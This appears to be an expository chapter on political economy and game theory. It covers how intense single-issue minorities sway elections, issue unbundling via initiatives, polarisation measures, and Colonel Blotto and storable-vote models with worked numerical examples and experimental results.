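Suppose that 90% of residents mildly prefer to ban dogs from the beach. The other 10% own dogs and vote only on this issue. The 90% vote on the harbour, and they split evenly between parties P and Q. If P promises to allow dogs and Q promises to ban them, P wins 55–45. Q has to make the same promise as P to tie, so both parties side with the 10%. Promising the ban would win more votes only if more than one in nine of the people who want it voted on dogs alone.

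List and Sturm (2006), in *How Elections Matter*, applied this idea to environmental policy in the American states. In their model, a politician sets the level of public spending and decides whether to adopt an environmental measure. Most voters care only about spending. Small groups care only about the measure, which "green" voters support and "brown" voters oppose, and they do not know the politician's private opinion of it. She can serve at most two terms. In her second term she cannot run again, so she follows her own preferences. In her first, if greens outnumber browns, she may adopt the measure to win green votes even if she opposes it.

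The greens need a reason to re-elect her, since she might drop the measure later. Suppose half of all politicians favour the measure, and 30% of those who oppose it would adopt it in their first term anyway. Then 65% of first-term politicians adopt it, and 77% of those who do (50 out of 65) really favour it. The greens should re-elect an incumbent who adopted it, because she is more likely to adopt it in the next term (77%) than a newcomer is (65%). If more than about 41% of opponents adopted it in their first term, adoption would be too weak a signal, and the greens would do better with the newcomer.

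List and Sturm tested the model on 48 states from 1970 to 2000, comparing governors who could stand again with those barred by term limits. They mainly measured state spending on fish and game, forests and parks, and other natural resources, which averaged about $27 per person in 1982–84 dollars. They classed as green the eight states with the highest membership of three large environmental organisations. In these states, governors who could not stand again spent less than those who could, by about 6% of the overall average. In the other states, they spent about 4% more. Where the last election had been close, the differences were about 20% and 9%. They disappeared for governors who had won roughly 65 to 70% of the vote.

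The model predicts this pattern, and governors' own opinions alone would not explain why the direction reverses between the two groups of states. But List and Sturm had no direct count of brown voters, so they assumed that states with few environmentalists had relatively many of them. Governors who reach a second term may also differ from those who lose.

Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2019), in *The Tyranny of the Single Minded*, avoid the second problem by following US senators within their terms. Senators serve for six years, and a third of them face election every two years, so at any vote some are much closer to an election than others. An earlier version, *Guns, Environment, and Abortion* (2018), sets out the model in full. It measures the strength of a minority by its share of the electorate multiplied by how intensely its members care. If nₚ and nₐ are the shares for and against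 a measure, and αₚ and αₐ their intensities, the advantage of the supporters is

Δ = nₚαₚ − nₐαₐ

Voters are more likely to know what a senator did recently than what she did years ago. In a simple case, a senator who opposes a measure that a minority wants will vote for it when χΔ is greater than k. Here χ is the probability that voters will know about her vote, and k is the loss in her chance of re-election that she would accept to avoid casting it. If the minority has no organised opponents, Δ is its share of voters multiplied by its intensity. The majority does not enter the formula because it is assumed to be indifferent. Suppose that k is 0.03, χ is 0.4 early in her term and 0.8 near its end, and the minority has an intensity of 1.5 and no organised opponents. A minority of 2% never gets her vote, one of 4% gets it only when the election is near, and one of 6% always gets it.

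Bouton and colleagues studied senators' votes on guns, the environment and abortion. They judged that most committed voters favoured gun rights on the first issue and environmental protection on the second, but that committed voters were evenly split on abortion. In the last two years of their terms, Democratic senators were 7 to 8.5 percentage points more likely to vote for gun rights, or about 10 points when comparing votes by the same senator. Republican senators were about 2 points more likely to vote for environmental protection. Neither party's senators changed their votes on abortion. Senators who were retiring or held safe seats did not shift, and the shifts were clearest where the committed minority was neither very small nor very large.

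The gun result is substantial, because Republicans were only about 42 points more likely than Democrats to vote for gun rights, but it rests on just 14 votes. The environmental result uses 397 votes but is small compared with the party gap of 38 points. These shifts understate the influence of the strongest minorities, since a senator who sides with one throughout her term never changes her vote. A minority need not be rich to have influence; Bouton and colleagues found that lobbying and campaign contributions on all three issues were tiny compared with those on finance or health.

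### Voting on issues one at a time

A separate vote on dogs would let the 90% get their ban and still vote for the party they prefer on the harbour. Besley and Coate (2008) study this remedy in *Issue unbundling via citizens initiatives*. In their model, two parties disagree about public spending, and most citizens also want a certain regulation. The parties may still nominate opponents of the regulation because their own members oppose it, a minority votes solely on that issue, or an interest group pays for campaigns. Citizens can't punish a party for this without also changing their vote on spending. An initiative, a proposed law that citizens put on the ballot by petition, lets them vote on the regulation separately.

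Suppose the public is split 52–48 on spending and 60–40 in favour of the regulation. One voter in five votes at random, with every split of the random votes equally likely. The party with the more popular position on spending wins 58% of the time. If only one party backs the regulation, it becomes law at most 58% of the time. If both oppose it to keep a minority's votes, it never becomes law. In a separate vote, the regulation passes 90% of the time, whichever party wins office.

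Opponents of the regulation can use initiatives too. According to the proofs in the technical appendix to *Issue Unbundling via Citizens' Initiatives* (2008), they may force a vote even when both parties' candidates support the regulation, because the random voters might decide it in their favour. In the example, such a vote would lower the regulation's chances of being adopted from 100% to 90%. An interest group can also spend its money on the initiative campaign.

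Matsusaka (2025), an economist who favours direct democracy, adds that initiatives can change policy without a vote, because legislators may give way to avoid a hostile measure. Citizens in 26 US states can propose laws or force a vote on laws already passed. Voters know few details of the measures, but Matsusaka argues that they can follow endorsements. On a forestry measure, for example, an environmentalist can follow the Sierra Club and a logger the timber industry. Corporations supplied about $2 billion of the $4.2 billion spent on Californian ballot measures between 2000 and 2020. But Matsusaka argues that initiatives hostile to business have been much more common than friendly ones, and that companies can't lobby a whole electorate as they can a legislature. Matsusaka finds limited and mixed evidence on whether majorities use direct votes against minorities.

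A harder objection is that separate votes ignore how much people care. Suppose that the dog ban gives each of 90 residents a benefit of 1 and each of the 10 owners a loss of 20. If the ban passes in a separate vote, the majority gains 90 in total and the owners lose 200. The ordinary election, in which both parties courted the owners, produced the better result by this measure. Besley and Coate say that initiatives have a role to the extent that society thinks policy on an issue should not stray far from what the majority wants.

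Separate votes also fail when the issues are linked. Suppose a town can afford any two of a new pier, a library and a tax cut, but not all three, and each of three residents wants a different pair. Each proposal passes 2–1, so the town adopts all three, which nobody voted for and it can't pay for. Grandi, in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, analyses this kind of failure in the same framework as majority cycles and the Ostrogorski paradox. Every voter's answers obey some rule, here that the town can have at most two of the three, but the majority's answers break it. Pigozzi (2005), in *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making*, likewise argues that the Ostrogorski paradox has a similar structure to cases where majority judgements on connected questions contradict one another.

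### Distance, sorting and alignment

Bundling costs voters little if everyone who agrees on one issue also agrees on the rest. When people say that an electorate has become polarised, they may mean that this has happened, but they may also mean something else. "Polarisation" can refer to any of the following:

- **Distance** is how far apart people's opinions on an issue are, whichever party they support. One measure is the standard deviation.
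- **Sorting** is how closely opinions match party support. One measure is the gap between the average opinions of the two parties' supporters.
- **Alignment** is how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts her opinion on another. One measure is the correlation between the two.

Suppose the town has 100 residents, and each wants either 2 or 8 on the harbour and either 2 or 8 on cars. Those at (2, 2) support P, those at (8, 8) support Q, and the rest divide evenly between the parties. The table gives the number of residents of each kind in each of two years.

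| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Residents at (2, 2) | 25 | 40 |
| Residents at (2, 8) | 25 | 10 |
| Residents at (8, 2) | 25 | 10 |
| Residents at (8, 8) | 25 | 40 |
| Standard deviation on each issue | 3 | 3 |
| Gap between the parties' supporters on each issue | 3 | 4.8 |
| Correlation between the issues | 0 | 0.6 |

Half of the residents want 2 and half want 8 on each issue in both years, so distance has not changed. The gaps between two randomly chosen residents on the two issues still add up to 6 on average. Sorting and alignment have both risen, but a survey that asked about one issue at a time and did not record party support would detect neither change.

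Sorting and alignment can also change separately. If people in the later year chose their party by tossing a coin, the correlation between issues would still be 0.6, but the party gaps would be close to zero. If people in the earlier year all chose their party by its position on the harbour, the party gap on the harbour would be 6, but there would be no gap on cars and no correlation between the issues.

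When voters' views on different issues align, a single vote reflects those views better. In the later year, only 20 residents have to choose between a party they agree with on the harbour and one they agree with on cars, down from 50. If alignment were complete, two platforms could represent everyone, and the Ostrogorski paradox could not occur. But alignment also leaves fewer people whom either party could win over.

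### Why parties may gain from alignment

Parties might welcome such a change. In Bonomi's model, identical parties choose different platforms to insure against swings in popularity. Bonomi also asks which kind of electorate is best for these parties.

A one-issue example shows how much the insurance is worth. Half of the residents want 2 and half want 8, and their dissatisfaction with a policy grows with the square of its distance from what they want. After the parties announce their platforms, a random shock, such as a scandal, changes everyone's opinion of the parties by the same amount. If both parties choose 5, the shock alone decides every vote, and one party gets all the power. Suppose half of the power is worth 0.7 to a party and all of it is worth 1, perhaps because the party gives the first jobs to its most valuable people. An even chance of all or nothing is worth only 0.5, so each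 party would prefer a guaranteed half.

In equilibrium, one party gives a weight of 0.7 to the residents at 2 and 0.3 to those at 8, and the other party reverses these weights. Their platforms are therefore 3.8 and 6.2. Each party keeps its own half of the voters after a small shock, and only a large shock gives either party all of them.

With several issues, the parties' payoffs still rise with the distance between their platforms. To see the effect of alignment, suppose that power is worth 0.4 to a party with a quarter of the vote, 0.7 with half and 0.9 with three quarters. The shock is equally likely to take any value from −80 to 80. The table compares the town in the earlier year with one in which everybody is at (2, 2) or (8, 8). Opinion on each issue taken alone is the same in both towns.

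| Electorate | Equilibrium platforms | Chance that one party gets every vote | Value to each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal groups | (3.8, 4.4) and (6.2, 5.6) | 73% | 0.545 |
| Two equal blocs | (3.8, 3.8) and (6.2, 6.2) | 64% | 0.572 |

If the parties offered identical platforms, one of them would get every vote and the value would be 0.5. In the first town there are similar equilibria in which the parties differ more on cars than on the harbour. Bonomi proves in general, for symmetric electorates, that if voters' opinions spread out along the line on which the parties already differ, both parties gain in the equilibrium they like best. Opinions can spread out this way without moving further apart on any single issue.

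A party may even gain when it becomes less popular with its rival's supporters. In the one-issue example, if the residents at 8 move to 9, the platforms shift to 4.1 and 6.9. The left party is now less likely to win those residents' votes, but its rival has moved away from the left party's supporters, who become more loyal. Both parties' payoffs rise.

The result depends on parties valuing each gain in power less than the last. That fits a legislature better than a presidency, because a party with 45% of the seats still has jobs and influence. Bonomi shows that the platforms move closer together as the rules give more power to the majority party, and in the limit both parties offer the median position. The proofs with several issues also assume that voters judge platforms by squared distance from their own positions and that opinion is evenly balanced around a centre. Giving the issues unequal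 weights only rescales them.

The model also takes voters' opinions as given when the election starts. It explains why both parties would benefit from an aligned electorate, but not how they would create one. Bonomi refers to separate experiments in which political messages aligned people's opinions across issues.

### Identity

Nicola Gennaioli and Guido Tabellini explain alignment through voters' attachment to groups. People who identify with a group shift their opinions towards whatever distinguishes it from its opponents. In the simple form that Bonomi takes from a 2021 paper written with them, a voter whose own ideal point is x comes to want

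x + θ × (her group's typical policy − the other group's typical policy)

where θ measures the strength of identity. Suppose that the groups are the two parties' supporters in the town with four equal groups, that the typical policies are the platforms in the table, and that θ is 0.5. The platforms differ by 2.4 on the harbour and 1.2 on cars, so every Q supporter moves up by 1.2 on the harbour and 0.6 on cars, and every P supporter moves down by the same amounts. A resident at (8, 2), who is closer to Q, moves to (9.2, 2.6). She now wants more car-free streets because Q does, although her own opinion had been on P's side of the question.

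The correlation between the two issues rises from 0 to about 0.2, and the standard deviation on the harbour rises from 3 to 4.2, so this kind of identity increases distance as well as alignment. Surveys could help to separate the explanations. If alignment rose while opinions on each issue stayed equally spread out, as in the table of two years, this kind of identity could not be the whole cause.

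Bonomi describes Gennaioli and Tabellini's work as one of several theories in which parties differ because they already have different followings, whereas the parties in Bonomi's own model start out identical. But the two mechanisms can reinforce each other. Different platforms strengthen identities, which pushes voters apart and lets the parties differ more. With one issue, two groups of voters starting at 2 and 8, and the values used above, the gap between the groups would grow from 6 towards 10 over successive elections, and the gap between platforms from 2.4 towards 4. If θ were 1.25 or more, both gaps would grow without limit in the model. This loop requires both parties to keep paying for campaigns that strengthen identity, which they do only if the campaigns are cheap enough and voters disagree enough to begin with.

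### How aligned voters are

How much American voters' opinions appear to have aligned depends on the period and the measure. In national election surveys from 1972 to 2004, Delia Baldassarri and Andrew Gelman found that the correlation between people's opinions and their party (sorting) rose substantially, but the correlation between their opinions on different issues (alignment) hardly changed. The Pew Research Center found that the share of people who gave consistently liberal or consistently conservative answers to ten questions rose from 10% in 1994 to 21% in 2014. In 2014, about four Americans in five still held at least partly mixed opinions. Bonomi cites studies published up to 2023 for the view that voters' opinions have become increasingly aligned.

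Sorting among politicians is strong enough to produce alignment by itself. In Bouton and colleagues' data, Republican senators were 42 percentage points more likely than Democrats to vote for gun rights and 72 points more likely to vote against abortion. If the parties were the same size, votes on each issue split evenly overall, and senators' votes on the two issues were unrelated within each party, those gaps alone would give a correlation between the two votes of 0.42 × 0.72, or about 0.3.

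*Issue-bundling*, a US survey experiment, varied only the number of candidates and kept their platforms fixed. People's votes matched their policy preferences more closely in a hypothetical four-party system than in a two-party one on both economic and moral questions, and the improvement was much greater on the moral ones. The extra parties would have made little difference if voters' opinions on the two kinds of question were fully aligned.

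## Dividing effort across issues, with and without a commander

The dog owners in the beach example beat a majority nine times their size because they voted on one issue alone. People who care equally about several issues can also gain by concentrating their effort, if the result on each issue depends on how much each side puts into it. Their opponents will then want to know where the effort is going. The Colonel Blotto game is the standard model of this problem.

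### Two commanders

In Borel's game, two commanders secretly divide fixed forces over several fronts, and the larger force on each front wins it. A tie counts as half a win for each side, and both want to win as many fronts as they can. In politics, the fronts can be issues, and the force can be money, staff or time. Effort here decides who wins each issue, whereas in the campaign models described earlier it changed how much an issue mattered or what voters knew about the parties.

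Suppose parties P and Q each have five volunteers to divide between the harbour, cars and the library. If Q knows that P will send two, two and one, it can win two of the three issues by sending three people against one of the pairs and two against the single volunteer. Q can do the same against any fixed plan. P must have at least two volunteers on its strongest issue, which leaves at most three for the other two, so Q's five are enough to outnumber P by one on both. There is therefore no pure equilibrium, because at least one side always wins no more than half the issues and could switch to a plan that wins two.

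P can protect itself by choosing at random. It sends three volunteers to one issue, two to another and none to the third, with all six ways of assigning the numbers equally likely. Q's chance of winning an issue then depends only on how many people it sends there:

| Q's volunteers on the issue | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q's chance of winning it (ties count half) | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1 |

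Q's expected number of wins is the sum of these chances over the three issues. It is 4/3 if Q sends 2, 2 and 1 or sends all five to one issue, and 3/2 for the other possible splits (3, 2, 0; 3, 1, 1; and 4, 1, 0). So Q can't expect to win more than half the issues. If Q randomises in the same way, neither can P, and the two strategies form a mixed equilibrium. P doesn't need to know anything about Q's plan, but it must keep its own plan secret.

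A fixed plan is safe only when the forces are very unequal. With 18 volunteers, P could send six to each issue and win all three, wherever Q sent its five.

### Plans that nobody can exploit

When the sides are dividing money, which they can split as finely as they like, there is a general solution for equal budgets, and Laslier and Picard (2000) give a short proof in *Distributive politics*. Suppose each side has a budget of 1 to spend on n issues, and P's spending on each issue is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 2/n. If Q spends y on an issue, it wins that issue with probability ny/2, or with certainty if y is more than 2/n. Q's spending adds up to 1, so its chances of winning each issue add up to at most n/2, and again it can't expect to win more than half the issues.

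P's amounts must also add up to its budget every time, which they usually wouldn't if P drew each one separately. For three issues, one solution comes from a course that Borel taught in Paris in 1936–37. It uses an equilateral triangle with a height of 1, the largest circle that fits inside it, and a sphere with the same centre and radius as the circle. P picks a random point on the sphere's surface and moves it straight down (or up) onto the page. P's spending on each issue is the distance from that point on the page to a different side of the triangle. The three distances from any point inside an equilateral triangle add up to its height, so P always spends exactly 1. Each distance is also equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2/3, because the surface area of a slice of a sphere depends only on the slice's thickness. With more issues, a regular polygon replaces the triangle.

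Jean Ville published Borel's course in 1938. In a 1950 research memorandum, Oliver Gross and Robert Wagner extended the solution to any number of fronts and solved the game for unequal forces on two fronts. The memorandum also gave Colonel Blotto his name, according to *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026). Brian Roberson solved the game for unequal budgets and three or more fronts in 2006.

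In Roberson's solution, the richer side spends a uniformly random amount on each issue, from nothing to twice its average per issue. Let r be the poorer side's budget as a fraction of the richer side's. The poorer side has to give up some issues completely to compete on the others, so it ignores each issue with probability 1 − r and otherwise draws from the same range as its rival. It therefore wins a share r/2 of the issues, or a third with two thirds of its rival's budget and a quarter with half.

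This holds when r is above 2/n. If r is between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n, the poorer side does a little worse, and its share is

2/n − 2/(n²r)

With four issues and r = 0.4, for example, the poorer side wins 18.75% of the issues instead of 20%. It fights on two issues on average and may spend anything up to its whole budget on each. The richer side can match that whole budget on an average of one issue in four, where it never loses. Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, withdrew a claim that the richer side's spending had to follow this distribution, but the shares of issues won did not change. If r is below 1/n, the richer side can spend more than its rival's whole budget on every issue, so it wins them all.

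Dividing effort is harder to analyse when it comes in whole units, such as volunteers or votes. Hart (2008), in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*, found optimal strategies whenever the forces are equal. Dziubiński (2025), in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, solved most of the unequal cases that remained. The main gap is where the weaker side's total force is slightly larger than the stronger side's average per front. Open cases include 20 units against 6 or 7 on four fronts, and 7 against 5 on three. A computer can solve any one of these games, but nobody has a formula for them.

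### Budgets that hold only on average

Hart reached these results through the easier General Lotto game, in which each side's spending must match its budget only on average. A side can then draw its spending on each front independently, so its total sometimes exceeds its budget and sometimes falls short. The weaker side's share of the fronts is r/2, however many there are, and the same formula holds when some fronts are worth more than others. Paarporn and Marden consider this a good approximation to the Blotto game with about ten or more fronts. With few fronts, the Lotto game favours a weak side because that side can occasionally spend more than it has.

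A budget that only has to balance on average is a poor approximation for a party competing on three issues, because the party can't overspend at one election and count on underspending at the next. The approximation makes more sense when the fronts are voters. *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems* (Myerson, 1993) models candidates who promise money to voters. Each candidate draws every voter's offer independently from a distribution with an average of 1, and voters support whoever offers them more. With two candidates, equilibrium offers are spread uniformly between 0 and 2. Candidates treat identical people differently because a predictable offer is easy to beat.

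In *Distributive consequences of plurality voting versus proportional representation*, Giertz works out how such promises affect incomes. In Myerson's model, candidates make the same promises under plurality voting as under proportional representation, and the promises become more unequal as the number of competitors grows. Giertz finds that incomes after the election are nevertheless more unequal under plurality voting for any given number of parties. But if plurality voting always produces two parties, proportional representation leads to slightly more unequal incomes once it has more than five parties.

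In Laslier and Picard's model, two parties each propose a way of dividing exactly one euro among n voters, so a proposal is a Blotto plan. They prove that a party playing optimally never offers any voter more than twice the average share. In the solution based on the sphere, the poorer half of the voters receive 25% of the money on average and the richest fifth receive about 35%. They conclude that electoral competition leads to only limited inequality, although majority voting could in principle lead to almost any division.

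There is less evidence about issues as fronts. In *Elephants, Donkeys, and Colonel Blotto*, Yamshchikov and Rezagholi (2018) sorted the sentences of American party platforms since 1960 into seven subjects. They counted each subject as won by the party that devoted a larger share of its platform to it, and found that the party with more subjects usually won the presidency. They take this as support for a Blotto model. But the score was usually 4–3, so a single mistake about who led on a subject would reverse it, and their classifiers were right only about 70% of the time. The period also contains at most 15 elections, and a party that was going to win anyway might have written a broader platform.

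### Changing what counts as winning

Secrecy is needed because the larger force takes the whole front. It is no longer needed if a side's chance of winning an issue equals its share of the total effort there. If P spreads six units evenly over three issues, Q expects to win 1.5 issues by doing the same. If Q instead puts three units into each of two issues, it has a 60% chance of winning each and no chance on the third, so it expects to win 1.2 issues. An even spread is now a pure equilibrium, whereas under the winner-takes-all rule Q's uneven split would have won two issues for certain. *Blotto Games with Costly Winnings* calls this the stochastic version of the game. It is probably closer to persuasion, where an extra leaflet seldom changes the result on its own.

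Other variants change the aim. Paarporn and Marden describe a defender who must hold all n fronts against an attacker who needs only one, as when a single scandal can ruin a campaign. The defender draws one random amount and puts that amount on every front, while the attacker puts everything on one front chosen at random. Suppose the defender has budget X, the attacker has budget Y, and each side needs to stay within its budget only on average. If X is less than nY, the defender succeeds with probability X/(2nY), which is one in eight with equal budgets and four fronts. A side may also have a head start on some fronts, which could represent an issue that a party owns. If the aim is to win a majority of the fronts, with no credit for extra ones, mathematicians have exact solutions only for three fronts.

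Two results from 2026 concern how hard it is to compute equilibria. In the ordinary Blotto game between two sides, a computer can find an equilibrium quickly, even though there are about 4.3 trillion ways to divide 100 units over ten issues. The payoffs depend only on the probability that a side puts each amount on each issue, so the computer can work with those probabilities instead of with every possible division.

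This method fails when several players compete, each with their own values for the fronts. Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *The Complexity of Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Games with Player-Specific Values*, prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium is then PPAD-hard with only three units per player. A fast method for these games would therefore give a fast method for finding equilibria in any game, and none is known. If each player has a single unit and ties split the prize equally, a pure equilibrium is easy to find. Pollatos and Kontogiannis (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games*, show that the problem is still hard with five players. It can be hard even with two players and two fronts, if one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. If everyone who ties for first place receives the full prize, there is always a pure equilibrium that a computer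 can find quickly.

These results describe the worst cases, so many realistic contests may be easier. But they make it less plausible that several parties with different priorities would always reach an equilibrium.

### Without a commander

Each of these players controls its whole force. *Democracy for Polarized Committees* (Casella, Laslier and Macé, 2017) instead studies sides made up of people who decide for themselves. A committee votes on K separate proposals. The same M members support every proposal, and the other m (m ≤ M) oppose every one. If everyone casts one vote on each proposal, the majority wins them all.

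Under the rule that Casella and colleagues examine, called storable votes, each member has K votes and can spread them over the proposals as she likes. The side that casts more votes on a proposal wins it, and a coin toss settles ties. Alessandra Casella first proposed storable votes in 2005. The proposals all matter equally to everyone, and each member wants her side to win as many as possible. If the minority casts sₖ votes in total on proposal k and the majority casts tₖ, a minority member's payoff is

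g = (1/K) Σₖ wₖ, where wₖ = 1 if sₖ > tₖ, ½ if sₖ = tₖ, and 0 if sₖ < tₖ

and a majority member's payoff is 1 − g. Within each group everyone has the same aim, but nobody can give orders.

The smallest interesting example has two majority members, one minority member and two proposals, so each person has two votes. The minority member picks a proposal by coin toss and puts both her votes on it. The table shows the share of proposals she can expect to win, depending on how the majority members split their four votes between the proposals.

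| Majority's votes on the two proposals | She picks the first | She picks the second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 and 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 4 and 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

In the first row, she ties on whichever proposal she chooses, which is worth half a proposal out of two. In the last row, even if she chooses the proposal with all four majority votes, she has an even chance of winning the other, because nobody votes on it and a coin toss decides it. The results are the same if the two proposals are swapped, so on average she wins at least a quarter of the proposals, even if the majority members plan their votes together. This guarantee depends on her choosing at random. If the majority members knew that she would choose the first proposal, they could put three votes there and one on the second, and win both.

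The majority can also keep her from getting more than a quarter. If each majority member casts one vote on each proposal, she ties on one proposal if she concentrates her votes and gets nothing if she spreads them. The majority's votes and the coin toss form an equilibrium.

### Why independent voters can't copy a commander

Larger groups generally can't imitate the plan that a commander would choose, even though their members all want the same thing. Suppose there are two proposals and 20 majority members, who have 40 votes between them. In the optimal plan that Hart found, the majority's total on each proposal is equally likely to be any odd number from 1 to 39, so one time in 20 it casts 39 votes on the first proposal and only one on the second.

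If the members choose independently, their total will almost always be close to 20, for the same reason that the total of 20 dice is usually close to 70. They would have to make nearly identical choices by chance to reach 39. Casella and colleagues use a standard inequality for sums of independent numbers to show that the probability of 39 votes in this example is below one in 8,000. They prove that, for any number of proposals, independent members cannot reproduce Hart's plans once the majority is large enough. Small groups sometimes can. With four proposals and two members against one, independent choices can add up to an optimal plan for each side.

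The obstacle disappears if the members of each group can talk in private. They can pick a plan at random together and then divide the votes among themselves. They have no reason to mislead one another, because their interests are identical.

### What the groups can settle on

Without communication the committee has many equilibria, some of which would not be equilibria between two commanders. With three proposals, five majority members and four minority members, suppose the majority puts all 15 of its votes on one proposal and the minority puts six votes on each of the others. The minority wins two proposals out of three. No majority member can change this alone, because her three votes cannot beat six. The majority has enough votes to win at least two proposals, but its members would have to move their votes together. Casella and colleagues prove that when each group has at least two members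 and M + m is at least (K + 1)²/K, there is always a pure equilibrium of this kind, with the two sides voting on different proposals. They doubt that real committees would find one, because it requires so much coordination within and between the groups.

They also prove that the minority must win something in every equilibrium if M is less than m + K. The majority's average lead is M − m votes per proposal. Without one minority member's votes, the average is M − m + 1, which is at most K, so the lead on some proposal is also at most K. If the majority always won everything, that member could put all K of her votes on that proposal and at least tie, so she would have a reason to change her vote. If M is m + K or more, there is an equilibrium in which everyone casts one vote on each proposal and the minority wins nothing.

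In the equilibria that seem easiest to reach, all members of a group use the same strategy, which favors no particular proposal. When the two groups are almost equal in size, each majority member casts one vote on every proposal, and each minority member casts two votes on each of a random half of them. When the majority is much larger, each minority member casts all her votes on one random proposal. These results hold under narrow conditions (one requires an odd number of majority members, the other a multiple of K), but the minority doesn't have to follow the equilibrium strategy exactly. Casella and colleagues prove that if M is no more than mK, the minority can expect to win something by concentrating its votes enough and choosing its targets at random, even if its members concentrate to different degrees and the majority coordinates the best possible reply.

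With ten majority members and four proposals, for instance, a minority of six would win at least 14% of the proposals if each member put all their votes on one proposal chosen at random. A minority of seven would win at least 20%. If M is more than mK, the majority can put more votes on every proposal than the whole minority has in total.

### The game in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues tested the game in 2015 with 135 students at Columbia University. Each student was Blue (the majority) or Orange (the minority) for a whole session, and had four balls to drop into four urns on a computer screen. Whichever colour had more balls in an urn won it, and each of its members earned 100 points. Students played in committees of one Orange member against two Blue, two against three, or two against four. There were three sessions for each committee size, with 12 students per session for the smallest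 committees, 15 for the middle size and 18 for the largest.

Each session had 20 rounds, and the computer reshuffled the committees after every one. In the first ten rounds the students could not communicate. In the last ten, they had two minutes before each vote to exchange messages with members of their own group. The theory predicted results for the equilibria in which everyone in a group behaves alike, and for two commanders when the groups could talk. The table compares the minority's predicted and actual shares of the urns:

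| Minority v majority | Predicted, no messages | Observed, no messages | Predicted, with messages | Observed, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 v 2 | 25% | 26% | 25% | about 25% |
| 2 v 3 | 25% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 v 4 | 25% | 24% | 25% | about 25% |

A minority half the size of the majority won about a quarter of the urns, and a minority two thirds the size of the majority won a third. The only sizeable difference from the predictions was in the committees of two against three without messages, and it was not statistically significant. Allowing messages made little difference to the results.

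The students reached these results without following the predicted strategies closely. In the rounds without messages, at least 40% of the choices in every group differed from the prediction. Nearly all the minority members understood that they had to concentrate their balls. Only seven of the 48 ever put balls in more than two urns, and for each committee size their most common choice was the predicted one. The majority members were less consistent. Many covered all four urns, as predicted, but about as many used only two or three, perhaps because they were trying to guess where the minority would put its balls.

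In their messages, students worked out the logic for themselves. In one round, two Orange players agreed to put four balls in each of two urns, while their three Blue opponents decided to spread theirs evenly because they thought Orange was not smart enough to concentrate its balls this way. Orange won two urns. Of these conversations, 84% ended in an explicit agreement. In the committees of one against two, the pairs of Blue players put two balls in every urn in 65% of rounds when they could talk, and in 13% when they could not. In the larger committees, both sides often put four balls in an urn, although a commander for the majority should never choose an even number there.

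Casella and colleagues call the voting rule robust to strategic mistakes because these departures had so little effect on who won. They also checked whether the minority had won only because the majority played badly. For each session, they calculated a perfectly coordinated majority's best reply to the minority's actual choices. Against that reply, the minority would still have won between 16% of the urns (two against four, without messages) and 28% (two against three, with messages). The reverse calculation shows that the majority's choices left more room for the other side to improve. In the committees of two against three without messages, a perfectly informed minority could have won about 43% of the urns instead of 33%.

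Some of the minority's unpredictability arose because the computer reshuffled the committees, so each Orange group was a new pair of people in most rounds. Casella and colleagues did not separate this from the students' own randomising. In a real council the same minority would face the same majority for years. It might learn to coordinate without speaking, but its opponents might also learn its habits. Every session began with the silent rounds, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of talking from that of practice, although the students' choices changed little over time. The largest committee had six members, and everyone knew how many opponents they had and what those opponents wanted.

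The experiment also doesn't show that a minority should win a quarter of the decisions. When every issue matters equally to everyone, each minority victory disappoints more people than it pleases. Casella and colleagues defend these victories as fair, because a society that cares about equality would not want the same people to lose every time. The usual argument for storable votes is instead that people can spend more votes on what matters most to them. They did so in earlier experiments, where players knew only their own priorities. The 2017 design deliberately removed differences in priority to make the strategic problem as hard as possible.

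Finally, the students took the four urns as given, but in a real committee somebody has to decide what to vote on. If the majority could merge all the proposals into one, each member would have a single vote and the majority would win everything again.

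## Agents who each pick one issue

Each member of Casella's committee had as many votes as there were proposals, and could spread them out or concentrate them. A volunteer with one free evening a week can work on only one issue, so her choice is simpler. Donahue and Kleinberg model this situation in Private Blotto, the game without a commander that they published in 2025 at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference.

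### The rules

The game has M issues and two polarised groups, with N_a agents in group A and N_b in group B. Whichever issue an agent works on, her cost is

cost = Σ |result − her position| + c × (number of empty issues)

where the sum runs over the issues that at least one agent works on. With only two groups, the median rule gives each issue to the larger group there, and a tie gives the midpoint.

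In the town, suppose that A agents want 0 on every issue and B agents want 10. If *a* A agents and *b* B agents work on an issue, it costs each A agent in the town:

- under the median rule, 0 if a > b, 5 if a = b and 10 if a < b
- under the mean rule, 10b/(a + b)

It costs each B agent 10 minus this amount, so on any occupied issue one group gains exactly what the other loses.

The assumption that each agent contributes one unit describes volunteers better than rich donors. It also simplifies the paper's leading example, the corrective notes that users of X (formerly Twitter) add to posts, because a small number of contributors write a large share of the notes, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025).

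### Why nobody leaves an issue empty

Suppose there are at least as many agents as issues, and c is more than half the gap between the two positions, which is 5 in the town. If an issue is empty, some other issue has at least two agents. One of those agents can move to the empty issue, where she avoids c and gets exactly the result she wants.

She loses at most 5 on her old issue. Under the median rule, one departure can turn a win into a tie or a tie into a loss, but never a win into a loss. Under the mean rule, her loss is 10b/((a + b)(a + b − 1)), which is largest when she leaves a single opponent behind and the result moves from 5 to 10. So she gains by moving, and no arrangement with an empty issue is stable. An agent who is alone on an issue never leaves it, because she would gain at most 5 by helping elsewhere.

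Donahue and Kleinberg's condition is that c is at least half the gap. When c is exactly half the gap, nobody gains by leaving an issue empty, but if an A agent and a B agent share the harbour while cars is empty, neither gains by moving to cars. The results below assume that c is more than half the gap.

Under this condition, the distance between the groups doesn't affect what anyone does, because every cost is that distance multiplied by a fraction that depends only on how many agents of each kind are on each issue. Groups that disagree mildly therefore divide themselves among the issues just as bitter opponents do, provided that both dislike an empty issue enough.

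### Three against one

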